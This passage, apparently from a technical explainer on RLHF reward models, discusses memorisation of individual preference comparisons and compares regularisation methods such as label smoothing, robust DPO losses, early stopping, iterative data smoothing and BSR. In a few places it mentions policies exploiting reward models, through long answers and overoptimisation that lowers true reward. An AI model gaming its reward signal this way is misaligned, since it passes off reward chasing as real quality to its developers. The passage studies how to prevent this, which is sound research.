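Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished memorised pairs from others. They used software and other language models to label each response on 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' own information about annotators, preference margins and, for PRISM, which model wrote each response. They trained a small neural network to predict counterfactual memorisation, and each of its two components, from these features. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and about a third for Community Alignment.

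The table gives the average size of each group's effect on the network's predictions, measured by Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. The figures are most useful for comparing rows within a column.

| Group of features | PRISM, pair in training | PRISM, pair held out | PRISM, memorisation | Community Alignment, pair in training | Community Alignment, pair held out | Community Alignment, memorisation |
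|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Preference margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Annotator's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Preference margin matters in both datasets. In PRISM, the larger the margin an annotator stated, the higher the probability reward models gave to the annotator's choice after training on that pair. When the pair was held out, the margin made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because a reward model should handle obvious pairs with general rules and save memorisation for subtle or controversial ones.

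This pattern fits the failure derived in the previous section, in which nothing in the data contradicts a lone preference. The reward models learned to reproduce strong preferences but could rarely infer them from other people's comparisons. Some of these preferences may still have been widely shared, since a 1-billion-parameter model with 63% accuracy can miss differences in quality that most people would notice.

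The training method may also have contributed. For PRISM, the researchers followed Meta's Llama 2 and built the stated margin into the loss. Meta's team had observed that this improves performance on clearly different responses and worsens it on similar ones, so the loss itself may have favoured pairs with large margins. Another possible cause is how different the two responses are. With fixed representations, one training step on a pair increases its own reward margin by

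step size × (1 − σ(margin)) × ‖h₊ − h₋‖²,

where the last factor is the squared distance between the representations of the winner and the loser. Training therefore fits very different responses fastest, and these are probably the ones to which annotators give very different scores.

Annotators in Community Alignment did not state a margin, so the researchers estimated it from how often different people chose each response to the same prompt. This margin therefore measures consensus rather than how strongly one person preferred a response. Part of its effect is arithmetic, because no single reward margin can make both sides of a split vote probable.

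### Styles and their exceptions

In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote a response had the largest average effect on memorisation. The reward models never received the names of these 21 models, so they must have distinguished them by style. They gave higher average rewards to the models that annotators scored highly. When a response from a usually popular model lost, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they had not, because they had learned a general preference for certain styles and memorised the exceptions.

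The apparent importance of model identity depends on the measure. On its own, it explains only 2% of the variation in memorisation, while preference margin explains 21%. The effect of model identity cannot appear in Community Alignment because one model wrote every response.

The reward models also usually had to memorise the result when a short response won, because they favoured longer and more complex responses. This preference was stronger on held-out pairs than on training pairs. A separate analysis used the underlying language model's representations of the responses, taken before reward-model training. In that analysis, the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs often had brief winners, some only one word long. The models usually had to memorise wins by refusals too, because they predicted that compliant responses would win.

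These exceptions are the closest match in the data to an odd response that one person happened to prefer. The reward models memorised them, but apparently did not learn a general preference for short responses. Although other training pairs also had short winners, the models still tended to score the longer response higher in new pairs. A policy would therefore gain more reward by writing long answers across prompts than by finding the few prompts where the reward model has memorised a one-word winner.

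### People and groups

The evidence that reward models memorise particular people is weaker. Annotators' backgrounds had little effect on memorisation in PRISM but a larger effect in Community Alignment, mostly because of annotators with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators came from a second wave of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics that could explain the result.

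They conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the group's prompts and preferences. But each training run left out only about a fifth of the second wave's members. If the models had learned a taste common to the group, they should have applied it to the missing members, but they did especially badly on those members' comparisons. They also did worse than usual on the group's comparisons when these were in training. Both results would make sense if the second wave's choices were less consistent, or varied more from person to person, so that the models could fit them only one at a time. A run that left out the entire wave would help to distinguish between these explanations.

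Verhoeven and colleagues also report that memorisation varied much more among one annotator's pairs than between annotators, which they take as evidence that differences between people don't explain their results. This pattern makes it unlikely that the models memorised everything a few people chose and nothing from the rest. But the models could still have learned an annotator's taste, because a taste affects only some of a person's choices. If a reward model had learned one annotator's fondness for short answers, memorisation would be high on pairs where that person chose the shorter answer and low on the others, which would also produce variation among one annotator's pairs.

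### From memorised pairs to extreme rewards

With only five held-out runs for each pair, the estimate for any one pair is noisy. If the probability a model assigns to a choice varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of counterfactual memorisation is about 0.1. Averages over thousands of pairs are much more reliable, but a list of the most memorised pairs will include some by chance. The regression shows only which features accompany memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues note that establishing causes would require controlled changes to the models' internal representations.

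The results may not carry over directly to the reward models that developers use. Training for three passes probably increased memorisation, but altering so few parameters probably reduced it. Earlier studies found that such methods cause less memorisation than full fine-tuning. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorisation, but the researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

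Counterfactual memorisation is also a poor measure of how extreme the rewards became. Raising a reward margin from 5 to 10 raises the corresponding probability from 0.993 to 0.99995, so the measure changes by less than 0.01. For a policy trained with β = 1, the same increase in margin multiplies a response's odds by about 150. The researchers also added a term to the loss that keeps rewards centred, so their models may have given less extreme rewards than an unregularised model would.

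Separate evidence suggests that reward margins fail to reflect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested each on 500 held-out examples. The models predicted similar margins for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's judgement. The models had not seen these pairs in training, so memorising their labels cannot explain the overconfidence.

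The finding about short responses also doesn't settle what happens with rare features, such as the rhyme in the earlier example, because length differs in almost every pair. The closest case in the July 2026 results is the roughly 1% of PRISM pairs in which a response was flagged as not being in English. The reward models did much worse on these pairs when the pairs were held out but no worse when they were in the training data, which suggests that the models had memorised the choices. But 1% of PRISM is still several hundred pairs. To test the effect of a single comparison, researchers would have to remove it, retrain the reward model and measure how much the rewards of similar responses changed.

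## Softening the labels and stopping early

The simplest remedies for memorised comparisons are to make the labels less certain or to stop training sooner, neither of which changes the reward model's design. Both keep the reward finite for a response that won its only comparison, but they differ in how much weight they give to one annotator's choice.

### A constant soft label

A soft label is a target probability between 0 and 1 that replaces a recorded win or loss. In label smoothing, the developer picks a small number ε and trains the reward model to give each recorded winner a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss for a margin d becomes

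−(1 − ε) × log σ(d) − ε × log σ(−d).

Its slope is σ(d) − (1 − ε), which is zero at

d = log((1 − ε)/ε).

This margin is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 2.9 for ε = 0.05, so a lone win no longer pushes the margin to infinity. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, rewrite the same loss as

−log σ(d) + ε × d,

which is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a charge of ε for every unit of margin. The benefit of a wider margin shrinks as the margin grows while the charge stays constant, and at 2.2 the two balance.

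Smoothing with ε = 0.1 is equivalent to counting each comparison as 0.9 of a win and 0.1 of a loss. Every response then has at least a partial win over each response it was compared with, so the condition for finite estimates holds for any set of responses linked by comparisons.

When annotators are unanimous, the best margin does not depend on how many there are. A hundred annotators make the loss a hundred times as large as one does, but it is still lowest at a margin of 2.2. With nine wins and one loss, the average target is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives a margin of only 1.5. After full training with freely adjustable scores, a response that one annotator preferred once would therefore have a larger advantage than a response that nine out of ten annotators preferred.

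The limit also applies only to the pairs in the training data. Suppose the reward depends on the number of rhymes, and the only relevant comparison has a winner with one rhyme and a loser with none. Smoothing limits the weight on each rhyme to 2.2, but a response with five rhymes still scores 11 points above one with none. Even an advantage of 2.2 can do harm if the KL penalty is weak, as in the earlier example with β = 5.

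Tests of smoothing on its own have found small effects. *GRAM* uses a generative reward model, which reads two responses together and predicts which is better. In the 8-billion-parameter version, smoothing raised accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7% on RewardBench, a public test set, but lowered it from 80.3% to 79.5% on another. In the 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose slightly on both. Wang and colleagues still call smoothing critical to their full method, which first trains the model, without preference labels, to write pairs of responses. Accuracy may understate the benefit, because smoothing mainly changes the size of the margin.

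### Random answers and flipped labels

Christiano and co-authors (2017), in an early paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers match the annotator's preference anyway, so the assumption amounts to a 5% chance of a flipped label. The probability that the data record a win for A is then

0.05 + 0.9 × σ(d).

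This resembles label smoothing, but it changes the model's prediction instead of the target. The predicted probability stays below 0.95, however wide the margin. After a lone win, widening the margin still brings the prediction closer to 0.95, so the loss keeps falling and no finite margin minimises it. At a training time of 1,000, a free margin reaches 6.8, compared with 6.9 under the ordinary loss.

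The random-answer model does make a difference when labels contradict each other. Suppose the reward model already favours A by a margin of 5, and one annotator picks B. This comparison pulls the margin back with a slope of 0.99 under the ordinary loss, but only 0.11 under the random-answer model, because a random answer is a more likely explanation than a real preference for B. This protects a well-supported preference from stray errors, but it doesn't help with a lone comparison that nothing contradicts. The model can even make the best margin infinite when the ordinary loss would keep it finite. This happens if A wins 96 of 100 comparisons, because four losses are fewer than random answers alone would produce on average.

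Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study two corrections to DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. They assume that chance flips each label with a known probability ε. The conservative version, which they credit to a 2023 note by Mitchell, is label smoothing applied to DPO. Their own robust version subtracts the second term instead of adding it. With L(d) = −log σ(d), the loss is

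[(1 − ε) × L(d) − ε × L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtraction removes the average effect of the flips, so the expected loss equals the loss that the unflipped labels would have given. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε, so the expected coefficient on L(d) is ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the terms in L(−d) cancel.

The robust loss worsens overfitting to a lone comparison, which has no others to average with. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the slope of this loss equals the ordinary slope plus ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.05, the slope never falls below 0.056, so the margin grows in proportion to training time rather than to its logarithm. A free reward margin trained with this loss reaches about 58 at a training time of 1,000.

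The table gives the best margin for several records, with ε = 0.05 throughout. The random-answer model and the robust loss share a column because they have the same optimum, although they approach it at different speeds.

| Wins and losses | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Random-answer model or robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 2.9 | infinite |
| 100 and 0 | infinite | 2.9 | infinite |
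| 96 and 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | infinite |
| 9 and 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method approaches the right policy as data accumulate, but the proof assumes bounded parameters, which rules out infinite margins. The noise also multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.2 when ε is 0.05 and 25 when ε is 0.4.

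Their main experiment used film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, wrote four continuations for each opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained on 10,000 comparisons. With DPO, the policy's average true reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 under the ordinary loss, 0.83 under the conservative loss and 0.99 under the robust loss, which matched the result with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the figures were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, so smoothing helped the reward model even though it hurt DPO.

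This setting suits the robust loss because the errors were independent and thousands of comparisons all concerned the same quality, positive sentiment. Training also went through the data only about 1.6 times, so margins had little time to become extreme. The robust loss did best on Anthropic's HH data too, where the researchers kept the original labels. It improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter policy by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. However, the researchers picked ε = 0.1 because it worked best for the robust loss, then used the same value for the conservative one.

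Choosing ε is difficult because nobody knows the true rate of flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests values between 0.05 and 0.2. The small study described earlier, in which people judged the same pairs twice, implies a rate of about 0.2. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that a program that looks for suspect labels flagged 39% of pairs in HH. If all of those were random flips, the robust loss would need about 20 times as much data as training on clean labels would, but many are probably close calls or differences in taste.

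The names of these methods can also be misleading. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative formula robust DPO. A developer who wants to limit each margin needs the formula with the plus sign, whatever its name.

### Correcting labels pair by pair

A constant ε applies the same correction to an obvious mistake and an obvious preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* describes an attempt to tell them apart by training ten reward models on the HH comparisons, each in a different random order, and averaging their margins for every pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, so the models on average favoured the recorded loser even though they had trained on that pair. Other pairs had averages near zero. In one, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine. The winning response asked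 what kind of running interested them, and the losing one asked what kind of program they were looking for.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to judge pairs from the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54% of pairs with averages near zero and 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. GPT-4's judgments may reflect the majority's preferences, so its disagreement does not prove that an annotator made a mistake.

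Next, they sorted the training data by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth improved performance. They had also tried standard methods for noisy labels, which they considered a poor fit because such methods usually assume the same error rate for every example.

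Their result for the top tenth is the most relevant to extreme rewards. On these pairs, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss away from zero and greatly improved performance. The researchers concluded that the model had learned superficial patterns from the hard labels. They also tested an adaptive margin, which requires a wider gap between the two responses' rewards where the ten models already agree strongly. On its own, it helped the top tenth only slightly. Smoothing limits the gap between rewards, whereas the adaptive margin widens it and so could make the reward for an unusual response more extreme.

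Averaging ten models can flag a label as suspect only if other comparisons contradict it. If the only rhyming reply in a dataset won its comparison, all ten models can fit that win, and the method would class it as a strong preference. An unusual but sincere choice can also get a negative average because most annotators would choose differently, and reversing its label would record the opposite of what that annotator wanted.

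Newer methods adjust the correction during training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison. A comparison with an estimated probability of 0.5 has no influence. Above 0.5, training can push the model towards the recorded loser, unless the model was already confident in the recorded winner. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* gives each pair its own target margin and compares this to label smoothing. These methods still depend on what the model has learned from the rest of the data, which is very little when the response is unlike any other.

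*CleanRM* (2026) supplements noisy feedback with a few clean judgements, though it trains on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. The clean judgements could reveal a mistaken reward for an odd response, but only if they cover a similar one.

Researchers usually test such methods by flipping a fixed share of labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol and presents it as a stand-in for labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. Random flips simulate an annotator's lapses in attention reasonably well, but not their stable taste.

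### Stopping after one pass

Early stopping ends training before the reward model has fully fitted the labels, without changing the labels themselves. OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT's final reward model for a single epoch, or one pass through the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues cite the OpenAI researchers' observation that the loss on test data can rise after the first epoch.

The InstructGPT paper reports that even one pass over the data could overfit the reward model if all the comparisons were shuffled together. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. After shuffling, the reward model updates on the same response up to eight times in one pass, much as if it had trained for several epochs. The researchers instead treated all comparisons from one prompt as a single training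 example, so each response contributed to only one update. This prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the network processed each response only once.

Short training is still common. *GRAM* uses one epoch for each of its two stages. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses one epoch when it trains the whole network and two when it trains only small added matrices.

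Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early works with free scores. Suppose all rewards start out equal. Every comparison then has the same slope, so it raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, after one gradient step on the full dataset,

r(A) − r(B) = step size × [(wins of A − losses of A) − (wins of B − losses of B)],

with constant factors included in the step size. The first step therefore ranks options by wins minus losses.

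In the earlier example with a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, suppose that option 3 wins its only comparison, against option 1. After one step, option 1 has a net score of 731 − 270 = 461, option 3 has 1 and option 2 has −462, so the best option comes first. If option 3 loses instead, its net score is −1 and the order stays the same.

Wins minus losses is a crude measure of quality because it also depends on how often annotators saw each option. Options 2 and 3 have the same true reward, yet their net scores are hundreds of points apart. An option that wins 5,100 of 10,000 comparisons has a net score of 200, while one that wins 90 of 100 has a net score of 80. In typical RLHF data, where each response appears in one comparison, every winner has a score of 1.

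The rule is more informative when responses share features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and all weights start at zero, the first step gives each feature a weight proportional to its total value in the winning responses minus its total value in the losing ones. If sympathetic responses win 731 comparisons against unsympathetic ones and lose 269, the weight on sympathy is then 462 times as large as the weight on a rhyme that appeared in one winning response. Unlike label smoothing, early stopping makes the reward depend on the amount of evidence.

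An epoch usually consists of many steps, so it matters how quickly this advantage disappears. If training adjusts the two margins in the three-option example directly and independently, the thousand comparisons bring the margin between options 1 and 2 within about 2% of its best value by a training time of 0.02. By then, a lone win has given option 3 a lead of only 0.01, and that lead does not reach 1 until a training time of 2.7. The developer can therefore stop anywhere between these two times, a more than hundredfold range, and get a sensible result.

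Real reward models leave less room for early stopping than this. With 128 comparisons in each step, one pass through HH's 169,352 pairs takes about 1,300 steps. In the memorisation experiments described earlier, one pass was enough for reward models to retain details of individual comparisons. Stopping sooner would reduce memorisation but also leave less time to learn subtle preferences that many annotators share.

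### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to keep learning well-supported preferences without fitting the rare ones. The method changes the labels as training proceeds:

1. Start with equal rewards and the recorded labels, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
2. Update the rewards by one gradient step of size a, using the current labels as targets.
3. Move each label a fraction b of the way towards the reward model's prediction, so that the new label is (1 − b) × old label + b × σ(margin).
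4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

With b = 0, this is ordinary training. Otherwise, the labels and the predictions move towards each other, and the outcome depends on which moves faster. Each label moves at a speed set by b, regardless of how often annotators compared the pair. The reward margin moves faster for pairs compared more often, because every comparison updates it. A common pair's margin therefore reaches the level that the data support before its labels have changed much, while a rare pair's labels drift to about one half before its margin has moved far from zero.

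A short calculation makes this concrete. Take one pair with a free margin and k comparisons, and suppose each comparison contributes to the margin at speed a. While the steps are small, every rise in the margin comes with a proportional fall in the average label. The two stop changing when the average label equals the prediction, which happens at

σ(d) + [b/(k × a)] × d = observed share of wins.

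When k is large, the second term almost vanishes and d is close to the ordinary estimate. When k is small, the second term dominates and d stays close to zero. The table shows the final margins with b = 10a.

| Wins and losses | Maximum likelihood estimate | Iterative data smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.05 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 and 0 | infinite | 1.6 |
| 731 and 269 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

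Constant label smoothing would give the lone win and the hundred unanimous wins the same margin. Here, the unanimous wins produce a margin more than 30 times as large, and the preference backed by a thousand comparisons is almost unchanged. The developer has to choose the ratio of b to a, which determines how much evidence a preference needs.

Zhu and colleagues analyse the two speeds with two differential equations. Their Theorem 3.3 shows that, for a pair with many comparisons, the predicted probability ends up close to the observed share of wins if training lasts long enough for the margin to settle but not long enough for the labels to move much. By the same theorem, the equations have only one resting point, where the margin is zero and the label is one half. Over a very long run, training that followed these equations would erase even well-supported preferences, so the developer would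 have to stop before that happened.

That last result seems to come from a simplification in the equations. Suppose some annotators picked A and others picked B, and each label gives A's chance of winning. The equations use a label y for the comparisons that A won and 1 − y for those that B won. As y moves towards the model's prediction for A, 1 − y moves towards the prediction for B, when it should also move towards the prediction for A. The algorithm itself moves every label towards the prediction for its own comparison. Once all labels match their predictions, neither update changes anything, whatever the rewards are. Indifference is therefore only one of many resting points for the algorithm as written.

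When training stops can still matter in a neural network, because a poor prediction for one pair becomes the target for the next update and affects other responses. Zhu and colleagues found it useful to return to the best version of the model at the end of each epoch, because bad labels from one epoch could harm later training.

They also tried a variant that keeps the original labels but gives less weight to comparisons the model is unsure about. The true rewards are a stationary point of this variant, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments and still overfitted.

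### Testing iterative data smoothing

In the small single-seed simulation described earlier, Zhu and colleagues used a reward step size of 0.01 and a label rate of 0.001. They also tested a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts more from rewards supported by less evidence. This estimate overfitted just as the maximum likelihood estimate did, while iterative data smoothing did not.

For a more realistic test, they trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from HH. To have a known true reward, they treated the scores of an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used them to generate new labels under the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under iterative data smoothing kept falling.

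They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model, with a very weak KL penalty. The true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with iterative data smoothing. They had selected the version of each reward model with the lowest evaluation loss, so the ordinary models already benefited from early stopping. The same contrast appeared on a dataset of summaries, even though the reward models there differed little in loss or accuracy.

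The experiments used different settings from the theory. The label rate was 0.7 per epoch, so the original label's weight fell to 30% after one update, 9% after two and 3% after three. If the reward model gave a recorded choice a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, its label would fall from 1 to 0.72. By the third epoch, the model was training mostly on its own earlier predictions. The method therefore probably preserves whatever the model learned in its first pass or two and limits further memorisation.

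The known true reward also limits what the experiment can establish. The 6-billion-parameter model had learned from the same HH dataset, so any biases it learned from the annotators counted as correct. The new labels varied only by chance around one set of rewards and didn't reflect differences between people. With real annotators, the reward model could learn one prolific annotator's taste during the first pass, and the label updates would then move other annotators' contrary choices towards that taste.

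## Penalising large rewards and preserving general features

A developer can also penalise large rewards without changing the labels or the training time. The simplest way is a squared penalty, which adds (λ/2) × r² to the loss for each response's reward r, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Other methods instead try to preserve general features the underlying language model has already learned, in the hope that the reward model will score unfamiliar responses better.

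### A squared penalty on rewards

A squared penalty is equivalent to a belief about rewards held before seeing any data. Suppose the developer assumes that each reward comes independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The logarithm of that distribution's density is −(λ/2) × r² plus a constant. By Bayes' rule, the most probable rewards given the comparisons are then the ones that minimise

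Bradley–Terry loss + (λ/2) × (sum of r² over all responses).

With λ = 0.1, the assumed standard deviation is 3.2 for a single reward and 4.5 for a margin.

Take a pair on which k annotators have all chosen the same response. The best rewards are d/2 and −d/2, so the penalty comes to λd²/4, and the slope is zero when

d × (1 + e^d) = 2k/λ.

At λ = 0.1, one comparison gives a margin of about 2.1 and a hundred unanimous comparisons give about 5.8. Constant label smoothing would give the same margin in both cases.

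| Wins and losses | No regularisation | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Squared penalty, λ = 0.1 | Squared penalty, λ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 and 0 | infinite | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 731 and 269 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At λ = 0.1, a lone win still produces as large a margin as nine wins and one loss. The penalty is too weak because it suits data in which margins of 4 or 5 are common, which would mean that annotators nearly always agree. A developer can estimate a better λ from how often annotators actually agree. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the 72.6% agreement rate cited earlier for OpenAI's annotators implies that margins have a standard deviation of about 2.4, which gives a λ of about 0.36. At that value, a lone win produces a clearly smaller margin than nine wins and one loss.

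All of this depends on counting the penalty once per response. If the training code adds it to the loss of every comparison, a hundred comparisons of one pair add a hundred penalties, and the margin stays at 2.1 however many annotators agree. The same happens in a network when the evidence is spread over different responses. Suppose a hundred pairs each contain a sympathetic winner and an unsympathetic loser, and the model scores sympathy with one shared weight. Each pair adds its own loss and its own penalty, so the best weight is the same for a hundred pairs as for one. So in typical RLHF data, where each response appears in a single comparison, a squared penalty on rewards behaves much like label smoothing.

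### Weight decay

Weight decay avoids this problem by applying the squared penalty to the network's parameters. Each weight then incurs the penalty once, no matter how many comparisons depend on it. In the same example, let the penalty be (λ/2) × w² with λ = 0.1. The weight on a feature that decided N comparisons, all in its favour, satisfies

w × (1 + e^w) = N/λ.

The reward model learns a weight of 5.2 for sympathy from a hundred pairs, and a weight of 1.6 for ending on a rhyme from just one. If the starting model ends 1% of its responses on a rhyme, a policy with β = 1 would do so in about 5%.

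The penalty also depends on the scale of each feature. If a feature's values become ten times as large, the model needs a tenth of the weight to give the same rewards, and the penalty on that weight falls to a hundredth of what it was. A network can enlarge its internal features during training, so weight decay on the final layer alone does little to limit rewards.

Christiano and co-authors (2017) adjusted the strength of weight decay while training networks to score short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For each network in their combined reward model, they set aside a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons as validation data, and they varied the weight decay to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio above 1.5 suggests that the network has fitted details that do not carry over to other comparisons, so weight decay should increase, while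 a ratio near 1 suggests that weaker weight decay would let the network learn more.

This rule controls average overfitting, but it can miss a badly wrong margin on a rare option, which is the failure that matters most here. As in the earlier three-option example, such an error barely affects the average loss, so it would hardly change the ratio. The rule also cannot detect that a model has learned one annotator's taste unless the validation data come from held-out annotators.

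Weight decay fits less naturally with reward models built from language models, because it pulls parameters towards zero, while the knowledge worth keeping lies in the values they had before reward training. The pull can also be negligible. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on graded comparisons, reports no improvement from weight decay on reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The learning rate was one millionth, and eight passes through the smaller of the paper's two datasets take about 1,100 steps. In the common form of weight decay, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by about 0.01% over those steps.

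### Centring rewards

Some developers penalise the sum of the two rewards in a comparison, adding a multiple of (r₁ + r₂)² to the loss. This looks similar to the squared penalty, but it leaves out the part that limits the margin:

r₁² + r₂² = ½(r₁ + r₂)² + ½(r₁ − r₂)².

The centring penalty keeps only the first term on the right, so it doesn't penalise rewards of 50 and −50 but does penalise rewards of 3 and 2. After a single win, the model can raise the winner's reward and lower the loser's by equal amounts, and the margin grows as it would without the penalty.

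Centring fixes the reward's arbitrary zero point. Without it, the average reward can drift or vary between prompts for no good reason, which makes it harder to combine the reward with another score or compare it across prompts. Centring does not change the ideal policy, which depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare with each other.

The memorisation experiments described earlier used a term of this kind, but that term alone could not have stopped the reward models from giving a memorised pair a very wide margin.

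### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, claim more for a related penalty. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), squares the average reward over a whole batch of B comparisons:

BSR penalty = [(1/2B) × (sum of all 2B rewards in the batch)]².

They add this to the Bradley–Terry loss with a small weight, usually 0.001, and use batches of 128 comparisons.

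The method grew out of an analysis of what makes rewards large. The reward is the product of the final layer's weights W and the response's hidden state, which is the internal representation described earlier. The margin is therefore

‖W‖ × ‖h₊ − h₋‖ × cos ψ,

where ‖·‖ is the length (norm) of a vector, h₊ and h₋ are the hidden states of the winner and loser, and ψ is the angle between W and their difference. Hong and colleagues found that ‖W‖ starts near 1 and stays there. Training has to widen margins by moving hidden states apart or by turning them towards W. In two models with 3 billion parameters, the average distance between winners and losers grew throughout training. So did its variance, with a long tail of unusually large values.

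They conclude from this that overoptimisation comes mainly from an excessive spread of hidden-state norms. They use that word to mean that a reward model improves on familiar data but not on new data, which is closer to overfitting as defined here. In their experiments, BSR greatly reduced the spread and kept norms in a similar range on familiar and unfamiliar data.

The formula does not explain that result. The penalty's derivative with respect to any one reward is the batch's average reward divided by B, which is the same for every response in the batch. The penalty therefore pushes the winning and losing responses in a pair in the same direction by the same amount, and has no direct effect on the margin between them. A batch that contains rewards of 50 and −50 incurs no penalty if the other rewards sum to zero.

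Hong and colleagues base their argument that the penalty restrains outliers on a different derivative, which has each response's own reward in place of the batch average. This is the derivative of the average squared reward, the squared penalty from the start of this section. At a weight of 0.001, the squared penalty would limit a lone win to a margin of 5.8, but the formula they print for BSR sets no limit.

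BSR does have some effect on the spread of rewards across a dataset. If batches are random and s is the sum of the two rewards in a comparison, the penalty's average value is

(mean reward)² + (variance of s)/(4B).

The second term discourages pairs in which both rewards are high or both are low. But with 128 comparisons in a batch and a weight of 0.001, the coefficient on the variance is only about two millionths, and a wide margin between the two responses does not increase this term. If BSR prevents extreme margins, it must do so indirectly, by affecting how the shared parameters change during training.

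#### Tests on new prompts and new styles

To test BSR, Hong and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from 17 language models. They trained on 51,200 comparisons and created four test settings. The first had different responses to the training prompts from the same 17 models, the second had new prompts, the third had responses from four new models, and the fourth had both new prompts and new models. They trained each reward model with four random seeds.

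Hong and colleagues compared BSR with three other changes to the loss. A hinge loss stops falling once the margin reaches a fixed size. A normalised loss divides the margin by the overall size of the two rewards. The third loss pushes margins even wider than usual, and they expected it to do worse.

The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, in that order. The first column of results shows accuracy. The others show Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

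| Loss | Same prompts and models | New prompts | New models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 84.8% / 85.0% | 0.679 / 0.705 | 0.620 / 0.592 | 0.609 / 0.587 |
| Hinge | 84.6% / 84.9% | 0.683 / 0.698 | 0.621 / 0.578 | 0.610 / 0.569 |
| Normalised | 81.6% / 82.7% | 0.627 / 0.661 | 0.554 / 0.530 | 0.551 / 0.528 |
| Wider margins | 83.8% / 84.5% | 0.664 / 0.686 | 0.592 / 0.560 | 0.585 / 0.556 |
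| BSR | 84.9% / 85.4% | 0.702 / 0.720 | 0.640 / 0.599 | 0.631 / 0.611 |

BSR did best in every column, but the gains are modest. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so Qwen's improvement in τ from 0.587 to 0.611 corresponds to a rise from 79.4% to 80.5%. With the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the differences were below a tenth of a point.

Results with the other losses only partly support the explanation based on norms. The loss that widens margins did worse, as predicted. But the hinge loss, which directly removes the incentive for very wide margins, was no better overall than the ordinary loss, and normalising did worst. Hong and colleagues infer that the norm carries useful information and should be constrained only lightly.

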